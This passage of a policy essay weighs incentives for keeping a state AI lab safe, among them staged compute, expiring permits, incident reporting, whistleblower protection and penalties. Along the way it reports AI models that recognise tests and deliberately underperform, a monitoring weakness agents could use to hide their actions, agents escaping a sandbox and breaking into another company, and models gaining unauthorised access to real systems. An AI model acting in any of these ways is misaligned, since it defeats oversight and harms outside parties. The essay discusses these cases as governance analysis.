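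A halt, unlike a fine, can also give staff time to find and fix faults. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, where models train by trial and error, for about a month. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff used the time to test and repair the environments, and they flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks.

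### Six candidates

The government could release computing power or funds in stages, so the lab gets the chips for its next training run only after a safety check. It could also make permission to train or use a model expire after, say, six months unless an outside body renews it. If a contractor ran the lab, the government could cut the contractor's fee or end the contract.

Other possible incentives target individuals or help reveal problems at the lab. The state could require the director to certify that the lab's safety claims are true, and dismiss her if they are not. A law could require the lab to report incidents to legislators, and could protect and reward staff who report problems.

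The answers in the table are judgments by analogy with other sectors, not measurements.

| Incentive | Touches something leaders value? | Can the parent government quietly undo it? | Works under secrecy? | Rewards hiding incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power or funds released in stages | Yes, computing power and the lead | Yes, if the funder also runs the check | Yes, if inspectors have security clearance | Yes, if the lab supplies its own results |
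| Permission that lapses unless renewed | Yes, permission and the lead | Not easily, if a statute sets the rule | Yes, if inspectors have security clearance | Yes, unless inspectors run their own tests |
| Operator's fee and contract at risk | Yes for the company, little for its scientists | Yes, by waiving a target | Yes, but outsiders can't see the waivers | Yes, strongly |
| Tenure tied to signed safety statements | Yes, the director's job | Yes, by finding her another post | Yes, if a cleared committee holds the statements | Less, if lying costs more than bad news |
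| Incident reports to legislators | Yes, political backing | No, once legislators know | Partly, in closed session | Yes, if every report brings punishment |
| Protection and rewards for staff who report | Indirectly, through the risk of exposure | Yes, by sidelining the person who reported | Only if a cleared outsider can receive the report | No |

### Who decides whether the lab may continue?

Releasing chips in stages and renewing a permission are similar because both stop the lab unless somebody approves the next step. The main difference is who approves. A ministry that funds the lab to win a race wants the next stage to begin, so its approval may be as weak a check as the Department of Energy's approval of the schedule for reopening its waste repository. An outside body has less to gain from approving.

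Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal power. The lab's teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would submit one before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the lab, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Approval would need a supermajority, so if that meant four votes on a board of five, two members voting no could stop a training run.

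The US Department of Energy must give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board access to its nuclear weapons sites and respond to the board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to accept them. A board with the same powers could embarrass a state AI lab but couldn't make it stop work.

The permission also has to cover the right activities. A state lab may never release its best model, but thieves could still steal it, or it could escape its operators' control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Only the SAFE AI Act's approach would do much to restrain a lab that kept its models to itself.

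A safety check can encourage concealment if the lab runs the tests and reports the results itself. Its managers then face the same temptation as the English ambulance services that "corrected" their response times. Honest staff can also make convenient mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long.

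Unlike a hospital, an AI lab may have to test models that recognise the test and deliberately underperform, according to evidence cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. This would hide a dangerous ability from the lab as well as the inspectors. Monitoring can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Inspectors at a state lab would need enough access to run their own tests and check the fixes.

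The standard could also be so high that no lab can meet it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before the models can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely. Pausing may be the safest outcome, but it would weaken the incentive. If a careful lab and a careless one both fail the check, the director gains nothing by paying for more tests and may do better by lobbying for a lower standard. Smaller approvals would help. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board could allow a model for some internal purposes and not others, so a lab with partial evidence could still earn partial permission.

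### Reports that nobody has to volunteer

A report to legislators is the hardest of the six to undo, because the government can't take back the information once they have read it. It also directly threatens the lab's political backing. But if every report leads to a month's halt, the lab's managers will want to avoid reporting.

Suppose an outsider discovers one hidden incident in five, and the lab must stop for a week after any incident it reports. On average, the lab then loses less time by hiding an incident unless the halt for concealment is longer than five weeks. If the halt after a report is two weeks, the halt for concealment must be longer than ten. Prompt reports therefore need a light response, as they did under the threat of dismissal.

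Automatic alarms reduce the need for anybody to report incidents voluntarily. OpenAI aims for its system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the behaviour looks like a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. A statute could send the same alarms to an inspector outside the lab, so a manager would have to interfere with the system to hide an incident.

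Secrecy does not rule this out. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests adapting it for dangerous AI abilities, but with the reports going to the president and the project's own teams. The defence secretary must already send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, then publish them without the secret parts. Reports every six months are too slow for an escaped model, but a closed committee session could follow an urgent alarm within days.

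Staff are the best check on what the alarms miss, and protecting those who speak up makes incidents riskier to hide. American law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI risks are often uncertain, so a worried engineer might be unable to show that a danger is specific enough. She supports extending the protection to anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

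Employees can fear retaliation even where the law forbids it. The US nuclear regulator lets its employees take a technical disagreement to a three-person panel, and a representative can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. This would suit a state lab if the panel included people from outside the lab, because a director can influence the career of anybody who works for her. In a secret project, she may also be able to remove a critic's access to the work without explaining why.

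Protection keeps staff from being worse off for reporting a fault, but it doesn't give them a reason to make the effort. A cash reward might, though it could also bring false alarms. A cheaper reward would be to give the reporter's team priority access to chips once the lab resumes work. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would fail if colleagues resented the halt more than they valued the chips.

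### Fees and signatures

The Los Alamos case showed that a government can make an operator pay, but the fee has two weaknesses at an AI lab. It falls on the company that runs the lab, while the researchers who decide what to train may barely notice. It also depends on the threat of replacing that company, and very few organisations can train a frontier model. None would be left to bid if the government had merged them all into one project.

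A signed safety statement makes the director personally responsible. It also removes a common excuse, because she can't claim that nobody told her about a risk if she has certified how large it is. She could still protect herself by signing something vague. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, which would estimate the probability of each serious outcome before every major step. If the statement had to include that team's figures, the director would find it harder to rely on vague words such as "acceptable" or "aggressive".

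Dismissal is a mild penalty for somebody who can quickly find another job. A bill to ban artificial superintelligence, introduced by Representative Greg Casar, has much harsher penalties. According to The Standard, people who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. A ban would be harder to soften than a dismissal, because the government couldn't move the director to a similar post elsewhere. But a director who expects prison for a mistake has a strong motive to hide it, so the heaviest penalties should be for false statements, not accidents.

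### Why private labs paused in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped many of its research runs that used code or the internet, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. OpenAI says it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. It said meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

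Anthropic disclosed three incidents that July in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It paused outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, telling Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to product work.

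No regulator ordered these pauses, so other pressures must have been enough. The companies mention only safety and security. Observers suggest other reasons, which are plausible but unproven.

One pressure is the risk of losing staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more would have left without a pause. Researchers at a state lab could resign too, but they might have nowhere comparable to work if the government had centralised development. Secrecy rules could also stop them from explaining why they left.

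Private labs also watch one another. OpenAI's disclosure of its sandbox escape prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found three incidents of its own. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing projects have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals, and that a single project would lose these incentives. A secret state lab would lose outside scrutiny even if private labs continued, because they would not hear about its incidents and so could not learn from them.

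Outsiders can also put pressure on a company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times, and some of them could sue or stop buying its products. A state lab might have few customers, and as part of a federal department it could claim immunity from some lawsuits.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may fear a scandal, but they also want new products. Freedman said that how long the companies' safety efforts lasted and how strong they were would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to check that a model behaves as intended. A state lab would lack investor pressure both to be careful and to hurry.

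Governments were also pressing the companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, by December three serious bills proposed giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. The White House had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as covering AI companies. As with California's law, whether they would also bind a government lab would depend on their definitions. If they did, one department would regulate another, and both would answer to the president.

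Some writers would rather remove the profit motive. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for public control and mentions proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

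The Authority is a useful precedent in more ways than Kim suggests. Congress rescued its dam, but its reactors stayed shut until an outside regulator was satisfied. A golden share likewise works because the person with the veto does not own the rest of the company. The government already owns a state lab, so someone else would have to hold the veto.

### A government that wants to win

A government that builds a lab to beat a rival has a strong reason not to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of being overtaken may lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when safety tests are inconclusive. Forethought thinks centralising development could make the United States less likely to pause at the crucial time, because the project's whole justification would be to beat China. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a national project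 would probably face more pressure to hurry than a US-led alliance that was further ahead of its rivals.

In Konisky and Teodoro's model, the lost time would now be one of the drawbacks of punishing the lab. The parent government would bear that loss itself, whereas a regulator that fines a city sewage works loses nothing when the works falls behind. Current politics gives little reason for optimism. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, which he sees as critical for global competition.

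The best reply is that a government can commit itself in advance. Today's rules are easy to abandon because they are promises. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Forethought similarly argues that checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to reverse.

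A statute is also a matter of policy, but it is harder to break. Suppose the lab's permission to train expired by law every six months unless the board renewed it. To continue without renewal, a president would have to defy the law or persuade Congress to change it. Staff could refuse to take part, and legislators could point to a clear violation. Congress did override a statute for the Tellico Dam, but that took years and a public vote.

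The length of a halt affects whether the parent government will let it stand. The lab in the earlier example has a €5 billion budget, a one-in-five chance of getting caught and safety tests that cost €20 million. A six-month halt would waste €2.5 billion, but if the government would let it stand only once in a hundred times, its expected cost is €5 million and the lab skips the tests. A two-week halt would waste about €192 million. If it stood nine times in ten, its expected cost would be about €35 million and the lab would do the tests. A short halt can therefore deter more than a long one if the government is much more likely to let it stand.

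How much delay the government will tolerate depends on its lead. If its nearest rival is a year behind, a two-week delay matters little. If the rival is a month behind, the same delay uses up half the lead, and a president may decide that the statute is not worth following. Forethought notes that a larger lead leaves more time to pause later, but it also expects that a centralised American project might prompt China to speed up. The rules would be weakest in a close race, when the lab would be most tempted to cut corners.

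The rule's effect would also depend heavily on its exceptions. A national security exception like the one used for Gulf drilling would make the rule ineffective, because a state AI lab could claim it almost every time. A safer version would let the president postpone a halt for, say, 30 days if he told the relevant committees in writing, and would require a vote for a second postponement. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect, and a government in a hurry could build a good deal in that time.
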